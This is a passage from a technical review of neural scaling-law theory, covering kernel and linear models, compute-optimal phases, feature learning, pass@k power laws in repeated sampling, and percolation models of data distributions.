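Halving the reducible loss takes 4 times the parameters and 8 times the data, or 32 times the compute. The kernel theory that ignores training time gives a compute exponent of α_C = a/2 = 0.25, or 16 times the compute, because it assumes that the student learns all it can from each example. In simulations, Lin and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.54 for parameters and 0.34 for data, which imply a compute exponent of 0.21.

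Bordelon and colleagues had derived their limits with methods from statistical physics, letting all resources but one grow to infinity. Lin and colleagues instead proved upper and lower bounds that hold for any finite N and D and differ only by a constant factor. Their proof requires Gaussian inputs and covers only linear models trained with plain gradient descent on one example at a time.

When the task is too hard, with b smaller than a, a single pass does not use the data fully. It gives a data exponent of b/(1+a), while the best exponent with noisy answers is b/(1+b), which kernel regression reaches with the best ridge. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) closes this gap by training repeatedly on the same examples. Its simulations used a = 1 and b = 0.5, for which the exponent should rise from 1/4 to 1/3 if the number of passes grows as D^(1/3), or about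 100 passes for a million examples. Several passes gave better scaling than one when data were scarce relative to the model's size. When data were plentiful, both scaled alike because the number of parameters limited them.

### What limits the loss for a given amount of compute

Bordelon and colleagues found the best split of compute by balancing time against model size. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, analysed one-pass training of the same kind of model on answers without noise and found two further contributions to the loss:

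| Contribution | Size, for a greater than 0 | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | t^(−b/(1+a)) | The student has not yet learned the weaker patterns |
| Capacity | N^(−b), or N^(−(1+a)) if b is above 1 + a | N features cannot represent every pattern |
| Distortion | N^(−1)·t^(−a/(1+a)) | Random mixing spreads a little of each strong pattern over directions that are slow to learn |
| Gradient noise | t^(−(1+2a)/(1+a)) | Each step uses a small random batch |

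For a fixed amount of compute, a larger N means a smaller t. Time and noise then contribute more and capacity contributes less, so the lowest loss occurs where two of the contributions are equal. Which two they are depends on a and b, and this determines the phase. If a is greater than 0, there are three possibilities:

| Task | Contributions that balance | α_C | Best N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
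| b below 1 + a | Time and capacity | b/(2+a) | C^(1/(2+a)) |
| b between 1 + a and 1 + 2a | Time and distortion | b/(1+b) | C^((b−a)/(1+b)) |
| b above 1 + 2a | Noise and distortion | (1+2a)/(2+2a) | C^(1/2) |

The first row is the rule that Bordelon and colleagues derived. In the other two rows, it is best to stop training once distortion dominates the loss. More training would still lower the loss, but using the compute for a larger model lowers it more. The optimizer also matters in the last row, since another algorithm with less noise might have a different exponent.

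In the other four phases, a is negative, so the eigenvalues fall more slowly than 1/i and training stays stable only if the step size shrinks as the inputs gain coordinates. In three of the seven phases, the best N grows as C^(1/2) whatever the exact values of a and b. Paquette and colleagues suggest this may be a universal law, which would explain why Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in proportion.

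Only one of these three phases comes close to the exponents measured for language. In that phase, α_N = b and α_C = b/2, so the refitted Chinchilla parameter exponent of 0.348 would imply a compute exponent of 0.174, close to the fitted 0.178. But this phase has a < 0, where the theory requires the number of input coordinates to grow in proportion to N, and it is hard to say what that would mean for text. In the phase with a > 0 and b > 1 + 2a, the compute exponent is always greater than 1/2, far above the measured value.

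Paquette and colleagues applied the fitting method of Hoffmann and colleagues to simulations with 200 to 12,800 parameters. They measured a compute exponent of 0.648, against a predicted 0.643, and the best parameter count N grew as C^0.51 to C^0.53, against a predicted C^0.5. Agreement was worse elsewhere, and near some phase boundaries the measured exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could simulate in a day on one GPU. They see this as a warning for anyone who extrapolates measured scaling laws.

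### When learning features changes the exponent

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) studies a student with two trained layers, one of weights that combine the features and one of mixtures that define the features. A constant γ sets how fast the features change, and γ = 0 gives the earlier model. As in the model of Nam and colleagues, progress in one layer speeds up the other. The student's kernel grows during training, and the student learns all its patterns faster.

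The new exponent for time, χ, has to be consistent with the growth that it causes. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), the kernel grows as t^(1−χ), and the student makes as much progress in t steps as fixed features would make in about

t + γ·t^(2−χ)

steps. Suppose that the second term is the larger. With fixed features the loss falls as the number of steps to the power −α_t, so χ must equal α_t·(2 − χ), and therefore

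χ = 2α_t/(1 + α_t)

The second term is larger at late times only if χ < 1, which requires α_t < 1, or equivalently b < 1 + a. Bordelon and colleagues call such tasks hard. They call tasks easy if b is between 1 + a and 1 + 2a and super-easy if b is larger still, the same boundaries that separate the phases. To fit a hard task exactly, the student would need weights whose squares sum to infinity, so the weights and the kernel keep growing. Easy and super-easy tasks require only a finite sum, so the kernel stops growing and feature learning can reduce the loss only by a constant factor.

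The table works out the exponents for a = 0.5.

| Task | b | Time exponent, fixed features | Time exponent, learned features | α_C, fixed features | α_C, learned features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.125 | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| Hard (random teacher) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Hard, near the boundary | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Easy | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
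| Super-easy | 3 | 1.3 (set by noise) | 1.3 (set by noise) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The time exponent nearly doubles only for the hardest tasks. The compute exponent gains less, because the exponent for parameters remains b. The faster decay starts only after about γ^(−1/(1−χ)) steps. If γ is 0.1, that is about 100 steps when χ is 0.5 but 10 billion when χ is 0.9. An experiment near the boundary between hard and easy tasks could therefore miss the faster decay.

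Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on ordinary nonlinear networks with four layers of 512 neurons. The networks learned sums of waves on a circle, with the strength of the k-th wave proportional to k^(−q). Changing q or the activation function changed the difficulty of the task, and the measured exponents matched the predictions in each case. For example, with ReLU neurons and q = 1, a and b are both 1. The time exponent is then 1/2 with fixed features, and the formula predicts that learning features raises it to 2/3.

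The formula also matched networks trained on a million generated images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M it matched at first, but the loss later fell faster than predicted. With the values the earlier paper measured on those images, a = 1 and b = 0.15, the formula raises the compute exponent from 0.05 to 0.072. Halving the loss would then take about 15,000 times the compute instead of a million times. The theory therefore explains part of the gap between fixed and learned features.

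Learned features also remove the conflict with the refitted Chinchilla exponents. If b equals the fitted parameter exponent of 0.348, the formula gives the fitted data exponent of 0.366 when a is 0.55, whereas fixed features would need a value of a slightly below 0. But a theory with two adjustable constants can usually match two exponents. Testing this theory on language would require measuring a and b separately, from a transformer's kernel and the text it learns to predict.

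Like the kernel theories, the model uses the squared error, and it assumes plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Its learned features are always combinations of the N features it started with. Bordelon and colleagues imposed this restriction because without it a student with a single feature could fit the whole answer, and the student's size would not matter. The restriction is also why learning features leaves the exponent for parameters unchanged, so we cannot use the theory to determine whether real networks use their parameters better when they learn features.

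### Plateaus, selection and depth

A network can also learn features without improving its exponent. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (Worschech and Rosenow, 2024) studies a student network with as many hidden neurons as its teacher. Training changes only the weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the loss drops quickly, plateaus and then falls exponentially. The student's neurons all respond in much the same way during the plateau, which ends only when each begins to imitate a different teacher neuron.

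Inputs whose eigenvalues follow a power law change both later phases. With M hidden neurons and L distinct eigenvalues, the time needed to leave the plateau is roughly proportional to M²/L when both are large, so having more distinct eigenvalues shortens the plateau and can eliminate it. The final exponential decay becomes a power law in time with exponent a/(1+a), the same exponent Lin and colleagues obtained for the amount of data in a linear model. Simulations with 40 hidden neurons and 512 eigenvalues agreed. With a random teacher, b equals a, so the task counts as hard, and the theory of learned features would predict a larger exponent, 2a/(1+2a).

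The two results are compatible because the models learn features in different ways. In Worschech and Rosenow's model, each student neuron is close to its teacher neuron late in training, so the equations they solve are linear in the remaining error, as they would be with fixed features. In the model of Bordelon and colleagues, the improvement comes from a kernel that keeps growing because both layers train.

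Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained a power law even for inputs that vary equally in every direction, for which Maloney and colleagues had found no scaling law in a model with fixed features. In the simpler of Defilippis and colleagues' two networks, each of d input coordinates is multiplied by two weights in turn, and the output is the sum of the products. Training uses weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. In this network, that amounts to a penalty on the absolute value of each pair's product, which sets weak connections to exactly zero.

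Suppose that the teacher's i-th strongest coordinate carries a share of the answer's variance proportional to i^(−(1+b)). D noisy examples determine the square of each strength to within about 1/D, so the student can find the coordinates whose share is larger than that, roughly the first D^(1/(1+b)). The others contribute a loss proportional to

D^(−b/(1+b))

For b = 0.5 the exponent is 1/3. Apart from logarithmic factors, the exponent is the best a kernel can reach with noisy answers. A kernel reaches it only if its spectrum already favours the right patterns, whereas this network has to find them. With d = 1,000 coordinates, the power law holds up to about D = 32,000 examples, after which the network has found all the coordinates and the loss falls as d/D. The other network squares the output of its hidden neurons, and its loss follows the same law with D/d in place of D, so for d = 1,000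 the change comes at about 32 million examples.

These exponents require the right amount of weight decay. With too little, the student begins to fit the noise, and its loss can rise as the effective number of examples approaches d, before falling again. With too much, the student learns nothing at first. In the second network, learned features appear as a few large eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the trained weights, and fitted noise appears as a dense cluster of small ones.

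Defilippis and colleagues derive these results from equations proved only for a fixed ratio of examples to dimensions, and extend the equations to other ratios without proof. Simulations with 100 to 800 input coordinates agreed closely with the results. The theory describes the weights that minimize the penalized training loss, so it doesn't predict how many steps a network needs to reach them.

None of these models has more than two layers of trained weights, but a transformer can be made deeper as well as wider. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) studies the effect of depth in a transformer that has to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. If the covariance of the inputs is the same in every prompt, depth helps only when the number of examples is limited. If the covariance changes from prompt to prompt, depth helps even with unlimited examples.

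A plausible reason is that each attention layer can carry out something like one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. If the covariance is the same in every prompt, training can store a correction for it in the weights, and one step may be enough. If it changes, the network has to correct for it within each prompt, which takes several steps and therefore several layers. The theory also predicts the best ratio of depth to width for a given amount of compute, but only for a regression task, and nobody knows how closely predicting text resembles one.

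### How the parameterization affects scaling

The amount of feature learning also depends on the parameterization, the rule for adjusting the starting weights and step sizes as a network gets wider. This amount can vary with width under the standard parameterization but stays similar at every width under the maximal-update parameterization. In the solvable theory, feature learning does not change the exponent for parameters, and comparing the two parameterizations in real transformers is one way to test whether that holds there.

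Barkeshli and colleagues report preliminary evidence from transformers that the maximal-update parameterization may use parameters more efficiently than the standard one. If this includes a larger exponent α_N, it could save many parameters. Halving the parameter term of the loss takes about 7 times as many parameters when α_N is 0.35, about the Chinchilla value, but 4 times as many when it is 0.5. A larger α_N would also be evidence against the assumption that a network can only recombine the features it started with, whereas a lower loss at every size with the same exponent would be compatible with that assumption.

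## Power laws in repeated sampling from a trained model, 2024 to 2026

The exponents so far describe training, but a similar power law appears when a trained model attempts the same problem many times. A language model picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently. For some tasks a program can check the answers, as a test suite does for code, and the model solves a problem if any of its k answers passes. Researchers call the expected share of a benchmark's problems solved this way pass@k, or coverage. The model's parameters stay fixed, so compute grows in proportion to k.

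In repeated sampling, the components are the individual problems, and researchers can measure how fast the failure rate falls on each one, whereas nobody can separately observe the components whose improvements add up to the loss curve in training.

### Success rates over thousands of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used five benchmarks: two sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite). They drew 10,000 independent answers per problem, or 250 for the software repairs. The word problems have no automatic checker, so they compared each final answer with the answer key.

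| Benchmark | Problems | Model | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% after 1 | 56% after 250 |
| CodeContests | 140 | Gemma-2B | 0.02% after 1 | 7.1% after 10,000 |
| MATH | 128 | Pythia-160M | 0.27% after 1 | 57% after 10,000 |
| MATH | 128 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% after 100 | 98.4% after 10,000 |

For most tasks and models, the results fitted the formula

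−ln(pass@k) ≈ A·k^(−α_k)

where A and α_k are constants. When the model solves nearly all the problems, −ln(pass@k) is almost equal to the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, so the failure rate falls with the same exponent. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, list the exponents for seven Pythia models on the MATH problems. The last column follows from the exponent.

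| Pythia model | α_k | Factor in k that halves −ln(pass@k) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million parameters | 0.194 | 36 |
| 160 million | 0.280 | 12 |
| 410 million | 0.286 | 11 |
| 1 billion | 0.315 | 9 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.336 | 8 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.348 | 7 |
| 12 billion | 0.370 | 7 |

### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k rather than as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the 128 MATH problems one by one and found this exponential decline on each, even though the average over the same problems followed a power law.

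The two results are compatible because p differs from problem to problem. The mean of (1 − p)^k is a sum of exponentials like the one that gives a power law in training time, with k in place of time and p in place of the decay rate. Suppose that p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 (these constants are unrelated to the spectral exponents a and b of the kernel theories). Its density is

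p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b), with B(a, b) = Γ(a)·Γ(b)/Γ(a + b)

Multiplying by (1 − p)^k only raises the second power from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the mean failure rate is a ratio of two such constants:

F(k) = B(a, b + k)/B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + k)/Γ(a + b + k)]

For large k, the second bracket approaches k^(−a). The failure rate is therefore proportional to k^(−a), and b affects only the constant in front.

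For a = 0.5 and b = 1, the mean success rate of one attempt is 1/3, and F(k) approaches 0.886/√k. The table compares this benchmark with one where every problem has p = 1/3.

| Attempts k | Failure rate, all problems alike | Failure rate, Beta(0.5, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.270 |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10^−18 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 8 × 10^−177 | 0.028 |

On the mixed benchmark, halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts. The remaining failures come from the hardest problems. The share of problems with a success probability per attempt below q is √q, so 10% of problems have less than a 1% chance per attempt. That share is close to the 8.8% failure rate after 100 attempts.

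Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the exponent is α_k for any distribution, not just the Beta, whose density near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α_k − 1). They also prove that, under mild conditions, no other behaviour near zero gives that power law. A uniform distribution that starts at zero, for example, gives an exponent of 1. The decline eventually becomes exponential if every problem has at least some minimum chance of success, which is always true of a finite benchmark that the model can fully solve. Among 128 problems drawn from Beta(0.5, 1), the hardest would typically have p of about 1/16,000, so the power law would end after roughly 16,000 attempts.

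It is less clear why benchmarks have such a tail of hard problems. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that show a power law. If so, α_k is specific to a model and benchmark, and may not carry over to a new set of problems.

### Why larger models have larger exponents

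Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, gives a theory of how training changes the exponent. A linear student learns from D examples whose features have a power-law spectrum. The correct answer to each question is itself random, and its spread is proportional to 1/√τ, where τ varies between questions. The share of questions with τ below t is proportional to t^(h/2) for small t. An attempt succeeds if a fresh draw of the correct answer lands within a fixed distance of the student's prediction. (A language model works the other way round, with varying answers and a fixed key, but Levi argues that this changes only the constants.)

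If the student predicts the average answer perfectly, its chance of success on a hard question is proportional to √τ, because a wide spread puts little probability near the prediction. The share of questions with a chance below q is then proportional to q^h, so α_k = h. An imperfect student also fails on questions where its prediction is far off, which adds a second tail. If its errors are Gaussian with variance L and the answers have a typical spread σ, a rough calculation gives this tail an exponent of σ²/L. The smaller exponent determines α_k at large k, so α_k grows as training reduces L, up to a maximum of h. Levi concludes that developers should use compute for training until α_k is near h, and for more attempts after that.

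Simulations agreed with the theory, as did two tests on real data, one with photographs that people had labelled inconsistently and one with mathematics problems. The Pythia exponents also rise with model size, but those models differ in parameters and not in data. And part of their rise may come only from the range of k. When b is large, the Beta formula is approximately

F(k) ≈ (1 + k/b)^(−a)

Models that share a but differ in b therefore have the same curve, shifted along a logarithmic axis of k. Brown and colleagues saw this pattern among models of one family. If a = 0.5, the average exponent of −ln(pass@k) between 1 and 10,000 attempts is 0.26 for b = 5,000, 0.36 for b = 500 and 0.45 for b = 50, although the exponent of all three curves approaches 0.5 as k grows. A better model could thus have a larger measured exponent even if the tail of hard problems is the same.

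### Benchmarks that depart from the law

The power law fails if a benchmark has no tail of hard problems or if some problems are impossible for the model. In experiments on getting past models' safety training, one model's failure rate fell faster than any power law because every prompt succeeded within the allotted attempts. The Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues attribute to how little code the models were trained on.

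Between these extremes, the curve levels off. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) models this by adding a group of problems with p = 0 to a Beta distribution. The paper treats the resulting ceiling as a limit of the model that more attempts cannot remove. Benchmark errors can also cause a ceiling. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the listed answer to one of the 128 GSM8K problems, whose answer key turned out to be wrong, so its failure rate could not fall below 0.8%. The fit was also poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the formal proofs. Problems with p = 0 could explain that too, but nobody has shown that they do.

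Newer results also show that success is unevenly distributed across problems. *CurveShift* (2026) reports that a group of older models succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts at hard problems but solved only 7.0% of the problems within ten attempts, compared with 19.6% in a simulation with independent attempts. Newer models solved 27.6% on the first attempt. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-development tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three, and it solved ten of them every time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it should have solved about 22 within three attempts and only one or two every time.

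### Forecasts from few attempts

With n attempts per problem, a standard formula gives unbiased estimates of pass@k for k up to n, but larger k requires extrapolation. The usual method fits a straight line to log(−ln(pass@k)) against log k. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the success rates of single attempts and calculated the exponent from it. Their method treats a problem with no successes as having a success rate somewhere below 1/n. For the Pythia models on MATH, the two methods gave similar exponents. Both used all 10,000 attempts per problem, so the agreement supports the explanation but does not test a forecast. The forecasting test used artificial data with a known exponent, and the new method's relative error was about ten times smaller than the line fit's.

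Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, a group that includes several of the same researchers, found flaws in both methods. The points on the fitted line come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and their errors differ in size. The power law may also appear only at a larger k than the experiment reaches. For example, suppose that the failure rate is

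0.9·k^(−1) + 0.05·k^(−0.2)

Between 1 and 10 attempts, the failure rate falls with an apparent exponent of 0.89. Extrapolating that power law to 10,000 attempts gives a failure rate of 0.025%, but the true rate is 0.80%, about 30 times higher.

The distribution method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k because it sorted the success rates into bins of unequal width, which exaggerated the number of very hard problems. Kazdan and colleagues therefore fitted the Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem. They also gave each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or to the least-tried one in a tie, because attempts on easy problems provide little information about the tail. On MATH, CodeContests and a third dataset, their forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts came closest to the rates measured with 10,000. Straight-line fits often predicted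 success rates above 100%. On real data, the researchers could not easily separate the benefit of the new sampling rule from that of the new fit. 10,000 attempts are also too few to measure success rates much below 1 in 10,000.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that even with unlimited problems, n attempts per problem determine only n numbers about the distribution of p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. These are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, and pass@k depends on the first k of them. One attempt per problem therefore cannot distinguish a benchmark on which every problem has a 10% chance of being solved per attempt from one on which the model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. After 100 attempts per problem, the success rate is nearly 100% on the first benchmark and still 10% on the second. A forecast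 beyond n attempts thus rests partly on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, which a good fit to the first n attempts cannot confirm.

The tail also determines how to divide a fixed budget among many problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power law for any distribution with a power-law tail near zero and uses it to convert pass@k into the number of problems solved within a given total budget.

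### Choosing an answer without a checker

Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one answer is right, but without a checker, someone still has to find that answer. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer (majority voting) and choosing the one rated highest by a separate scoring model, called a reward model. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the selection method that gained most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting cannot benefit from rare correct answers, because they never become the most common.

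When a scoring model picks the best answer, more attempts can even make the result worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that this depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate among the very highest scores. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. Both kinds are equally likely to score above 3, but wrong answers are 110 times as likely to score above 6. The top-scoring answer is therefore often right when there are only a few, but almost certainly wrong when there are very many. Yano and colleagues also find that, even when selection works, an imperfect scorer can slow the decline in the failure rate on a single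 problem from exponential to a power law.

Comparing answers in pairs can avoid this problem. In *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a model generates several answers and then judges them in a knockout tournament. If the model sometimes produces a right answer, and picks a right answer over a wrong one more often than chance, the failure rate provably falls to zero as compute grows, either exponentially or as a power law depending on how the added compute is divided. The proof concerns a single problem, so its power law has a different origin from the one in benchmark averages.

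### Longer reasoning in one answer

Many current models use extra compute to write a longer chain of reasoning before giving a single answer. The (1 − p)^k argument does not apply to these chains, because each step depends on the ones before it. Theoretical work surveyed in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats the written steps as extra depth, because the network reprocesses its own intermediate results.

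*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) exactly solves a simple case in which a linear model infers a rule from examples in its prompt and refines its estimate with each reasoning step. After enough pretraining, the error falls exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate that depends on the examples. If pretraining is insufficient, the error falls at first but eventually grows, because further steps amplify the model's mistakes. More pretraining increases the number of useful steps. The theory covers only linear regression, and its error does not follow a power law in the number of steps.

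*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that additional reasoning helps language models less and less, and that too much can hurt. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) treats both longer reasoning and parallel attempts as a random search through skills. It reproduces an observed pattern in which accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, though this pattern cannot continue indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) concluded that no universal scaling law existed for compute used after training, partly because different strategies improve answers through different mechanisms.

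## Percolation, criticality and power laws borrowed from physics, from 2024

Many scaling theories assume a power law in the data, such as in the frequencies of skills or the strengths of a kernel's patterns, and derive the loss curve from it. They don't explain why the data should follow a power law. Other sciences face the same question about the populations of cities, the sizes of earthquakes and the number of citations that papers receive. Newman writes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that many scientists have wondered whether a single mechanism explains all these cases, though the conventional view is that different mechanisms produce the power laws in different cases.

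### Four mechanisms

**Mixtures of exponentials.** Radioactive fallout contains hundreds of isotopes, each decaying exponentially, but for months after a nuclear explosion their total radiation falls roughly as time to the power −1.2. It drops to about a tenth whenever the time since the explosion grows sevenfold. The theories of training time, rare facts and repeated sampling also derive power laws by adding up many exponentials.

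**Growth in which the large grow faster.** A paper with many citations is easier to find, so it collects more. Suppose that each new item starts a new group with probability q, and otherwise joins an existing group chosen with probability proportional to its size. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, derive that the number of groups of size s then falls as

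s^(−(2−q)/(1−q))

for large s. The main scaling theories do not use this mechanism to explain learning, but it could explain the Zipf's-law frequencies that the quantization model assumes.

**Critical points.** Some systems change behaviour when a control quantity crosses a threshold. Iron, for example, loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. At the threshold, fluctuations have no typical size, and their sizes follow a power law. Percolation is the simplest example, and one scaling theory builds on it.

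Optimizing a trade-off can produce a power law. A forester with a limited length of firebreak puts most of it where fires start most often, so the largest fires start where fires are rare. If the burnt area is inversely proportional to the length of firebreak nearby, the best layout makes the probability of a fire fall as the inverse square of its area. Compute-optimal training also optimizes a trade-off, but it combines existing power laws in parameters and data.

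### Percolation

In a simple percolation model, each cell of a large square grid is black with probability p, independently of the others. Black cells that share a side belong to the same cluster. When p is small, the clusters are small. As p rises they merge, and above a threshold p_c, about 0.593 for this grid, one cluster spans the grid however large the grid is.

The calculation is easiest in many dimensions, where clusters almost never contain loops and the lattice behaves like a tree. If every site has z neighbours, someone who follows a cluster to a new site finds z − 1 sites ahead, of which p(z − 1) are occupied on average. The cluster dies out if that number is below 1, so

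p_c = 1/(z − 1)

A lattice with 100 dimensions has 200 neighbours per site and a threshold of about 0.5%.

Brill (2025), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, reviews the derivation of the exponents. Just below the threshold, the cluster around a random occupied site has a mean size of about 1/(1 − p/p_c). The number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−τ)·e^(−s/s_max), where s_max is about 2/(1 − p/p_c)². This distribution gives a mean size proportional to s_max^(3−τ), which agrees with 1/(1 − p/p_c) only if τ = 5/2.

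In a cluster of s sites, two typical sites are about √s steps apart. A path in many dimensions resembles a random walk, which covers a distance proportional to the square root of its number of steps, so the cluster's width is proportional to s^(1/4). The cluster's size therefore grows as the fourth power of its width, and its intrinsic dimension d is 4 however many dimensions the lattice has.

Changing the details of the lattice changes the threshold but not the exponents. A triangular grid has a threshold of exactly 1/2 instead of 0.593, yet τ is about 2.05 on both. Physicists therefore put them in the same universality class, a group of systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents. Lattices with more than six dimensions form another class, with τ = 5/2.

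### Data as clusters on a lattice

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, treats every possible input as a site on a high-dimensional lattice. Two neighbouring inputs are connected if the same rule gives the right answer for both. A cluster is the set of inputs that one skill covers, so chess positions and sonnets would belong to different clusters. A network can learn an input with no connections only by memorizing it. Brill assumes that the format of the input, such as pixels or tokens, is unrelated to the structure of the world it describes, and so takes the pattern of connections to be random.

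At or just below the threshold, the data consist of many separate clusters. Brill derives that the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^(−2). Since each cluster contributes to the loss in proportion to its size, this is the quantization model with its exponent α fixed at 1. Within each cluster, the network approximates a smooth function, as in the manifold theory, and the loss falls with an exponent g. For networks with ReLU neurons, g = 4/d, and since d = 4, g is also 1.

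A network with U units of capacity has to divide them among the clusters. If cluster k gets u_k units, the best division minimizes

Σ_k k^(−(α+1))·u_k^(−g)

At the optimum, as in the forester's calculation, adding a unit to any cluster the network models lowers the loss by the same amount, so u_k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)/(g+1)). With α = g = 1, a network with 10,000 units uses about 1,400 of them for the largest cluster, half as many for the second, and none for clusters beyond about rank 1,400.

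| Data | What limits the loss | Exponent for capacity | Exponent for data | Earlier theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate clusters, easy to model | The number of clusters learned | α = 1 | α/(1+α) = 1/2 | Quantization model |
| Separate clusters, hard to model | Detail within the largest clusters | g | g | Manifold theory |
| One dominant cluster, above the threshold | Detail within that cluster | 4/d | 4/d | Manifold theory |

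For separate clusters, the smaller exponent sets the rate of improvement. When α and g are equal, a logarithm slows the improvement, and the formula gives an effective exponent of about 0.8 instead of 1 between 10,000 and 100,000 units. Above the threshold, the dimension d of the dominant cluster rises from 4 to the full dimension of the lattice as p increases. With 100 dimensions, the exponent would fall to 0.04.

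In this version of the quantization model, unlike the original, the network improves on many clusters at once and on each one gradually, so even an ability that depends on a single cluster need not improve in a visible jump.

### A problem with the ranking

The value α = 1 depends on how one counts the clusters. Brill ranks them by the probability that a random site belongs to a cluster of size s or larger. That probability falls as s^(−1/2), which makes the size of the k-th largest cluster proportional to k^(−2). But this ranking weights each cluster by its size. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, each counted once, and that number falls as s^(−3/2), the form Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson give in 2026. The size of the k-th largest cluster is then proportional to k^(−2/3).

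If the kth largest cluster has a size proportional to k^(−2/3), most data lie in small clusters, and learning the largest thousandth of the clusters would remove only about a tenth of the loss. The quantization argument then gives no power law. The exponent of 1 is right only if clusters enter the dataset at a rate proportional to their size.

### The toy test and the comparison with language

Brill's simulated data do have this property, because the simulation grew each cluster from a starting site. Each dataset had 316 clusters of 300 to 30 million sites each, and the target values changed by a random amount from each site to the next. The predictor was a form of nearest-neighbour regression, which gives a new point a value based on the closest training point. It has g = 2/4 = 1/2, so the predicted exponent is 1/2 for both capacity and data, apart from a logarithm in the case of data. Over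 50 simulated datasets, the median loss followed both predictions closely. In a separate test with 500 units of capacity, the best of 2,000 random ways of dividing the units was close to the calculated optimum.

These results support the formulas but provide little evidence about neural networks, because no network had to discover the clusters. The predictor received a complete map of every cluster and information about which cluster each point belonged to, and Brill fitted a scale factor to each cluster separately.

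For language, the predicted data exponent of 0.5 is above the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.366. Brill interprets the prediction as a limit, so language models could still learn more efficiently from data. The predicted parameter exponent depends on how capacity grows with the number of parameters, N. If capacity is proportional to N, the predicted exponent is 1, nearly three times the Chinchilla value of 0.348. If capacity is proportional to the network's width, which grew as N^0.387 in the Chinchilla models, the predicted exponent is 0.387. Brill leaves the choice open. A theory of limits is hard to refute, because a measured exponent below the limit could always reflect imperfect training.

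Real data would also have to lie very close to the threshold. If p is 10% below it, the power law in cluster sizes ends at about 200 sites. For the power law to extend to a million sites, p must be within about 0.14% of the threshold. Some physical systems drive themselves to a critical point. For example, a sandpile that receives one grain at a time steepens until avalanches of all sizes occur. Brill's model has no such mechanism. Brill suggests instead that people choose datasets worth learning from, because far below the threshold a network can only memorize, and far above it the dimension is too high for efficient learning. This could explain why p is near the threshold, but not why it would be within a fraction of a percent of it.

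### Later uses of the model

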